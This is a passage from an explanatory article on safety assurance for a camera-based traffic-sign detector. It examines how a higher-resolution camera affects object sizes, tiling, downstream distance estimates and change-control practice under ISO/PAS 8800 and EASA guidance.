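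The engineer can shrink each frame to the old size, give the network the full frame, or cut the frame into tiles of the old size. Two tiles of 1,280 pixels span the new width exactly, with no overlap. For the tiles to overlap, the frame needs three across and likewise three down. If they are evenly spaced, horizontal neighbours share 640 columns and vertical neighbours share 360 rows.

| | Frame shrunk to old size | Full frame | Nine tiles |
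|---|---|---|---|
| Input size | 720 × 1280 | 1440 × 2560 | 720 × 1280 |
| Width of a stop sign at 80 metres | 9 pixels | 18 pixels | 18 pixels |
| Width of a stop sign at 10 metres | 72 pixels | 144 pixels | 144 pixels |
| Pixels processed, relative to before | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| To retest | accuracy with the new camera's noise and sharpness | accuracy by object size and position, false alarms, confidence threshold, running time | the same as for the full frame, plus cut objects and duplicate boxes |
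| To document | resizing method and factor | input size, focal length | tile size, overlap, starting positions, merging rule, focal length |

Shrinking the frame to the old resolution preserves most of the safety case. Under Hawkins's rule, the old training and test images still count as relevant if the cameras perform comparably, because the resolution after resizing is identical. The engineer still has to check image quality, which depends on the sensor and the resizing method. If the new sensor is no larger than the old one, each pixel collects about a quarter of the light, and combining four pixels roughly restores the old amount. Keeping only every second pixel would leave the image noisier and add jagged edges, so a complete description of the preprocessing includes the resizing method as well as the final size of 720 × 1280. Shrinking the frame is also nearly useless for the manufacturer's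 purpose, because a sign at 80 metres is still only 9 pixels wide.

With the full frame, every object looks as it would have at half the distance through the old camera, which helps with distant signs. But if the training images contained no sign closer than 8 metres, the widest sign in them was 90 pixels wide, and any sign closer than 16 metres now appears wider than that. The final feature map of a ResNet-style detector grows from 23 × 40 positions to 45 × 80, so false detections can occur in more places. The fifth downsampling layer also receives 90 rows instead of 45 and no longer reaches the padding zeros at the bottom of the frame.

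Enlarging the old test images wouldn't add the detail that the new camera records, so they can't provide the evidence for this option. The manufacturer needs new labelled frames, which are probably the largest cost of the change. If the network does worse on nearby signs, it meets its requirements in only part of the input space, and the developer has to report that to the vehicle team or retrain the network.

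Tiling has the same effect on object sizes, but the array keeps its old shape of 720 × 1280, so a program that checks only the input's height and width would accept it. The overlap is ample for stop signs, but a 12-metre bus crossing closer than 36 metres may not fit whole into any tile. If the detector also has to find vehicles, the engineer would add a pass over the shrunken frame. Where a segmentation network allows exact tiling, it needs the same tests as for the full frame, plus a check that the tiled and full-frame outputs match.

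Software further along can fail as well. Some systems estimate distance from an object's size in the image. If the new boxes are in full-frame pixels and this software still has the old focal length of 960 pixels, it places a sign at 80 metres at

$$\frac{960 \times 0.75}{18} = 40 \text{ metres}.$$

Hawkins's example requires the system to locate signs to within 1.2 metres, so this error would violate the requirement even if the network found every sign. Testing the network alone wouldn't reveal the error, which is one reason ISO/PAS 8800 also requires tests of the integrated system.

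### Whether input size needs its own control

Under *change control*, a developer records each change to an approved system, assesses its effects and repeats the affected tests. One view is that this already covers input size, because a new camera is a new part and nobody is likely to overlook it. Part of ISO's specification covers retraining, revalidating and reapproving AI in operation, and EASA's definition of the AI/ML constituent puts preprocessing under the same assurance as the model.

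Supporters of this view can also point out that input size is only one of many settings that can harm a network. Others include exposure, compression, colour order and lens distortion, and a rule for each would make a long checklist that was still incomplete. The array's height and width are also a poor measure of what matters, as the tiles show.

Testing at several sizes would be expensive too. The six robustness features in Hawkins's example have three or four levels each, which gives

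$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations, and the data should include every combination that can occur. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind, so real images probably can't cover them all even at one input size. Three sizes would triple the number of combinations.

The argument for a separate control on input size is strongest for software changes. An engineer might crop the frame to save computing time, or a library update might change a resizing default. The camera, the weights and the operational design domain stay the same, and the program runs without an error. An engineer could truthfully state on a change form that the network has not been altered, and the procedure would then stop before anyone considered a new test. Exposure and compression can also change unnoticed, but few settings are as easy to check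 as the shape of the input array.

Input size is better recorded in the input specification than added to the operational design domain as a variable condition like weather, which would require testing many combinations. Most vehicles run a network at one fixed size, so the developer needs only one set of tests, conducted at that size. The entry should also include the focal length in pixels after resizing, which would reveal the doubled magnification in the tiles. Hawkins's preprocessing stage can already reject unsuitable images and trigger a safe state, so it could also check both values. This requires no new standard and gives engineers specific values to compare during change control.

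Systems that choose their input size while running are harder to control. Ahmed and Pizarro's drone detector shrinks each frame by an amount that depends on altitude, so no single value describes its input. Its developer would have to specify a range of sizes and magnifications and test across that range, and the extra combinations would add substantially to the testing.
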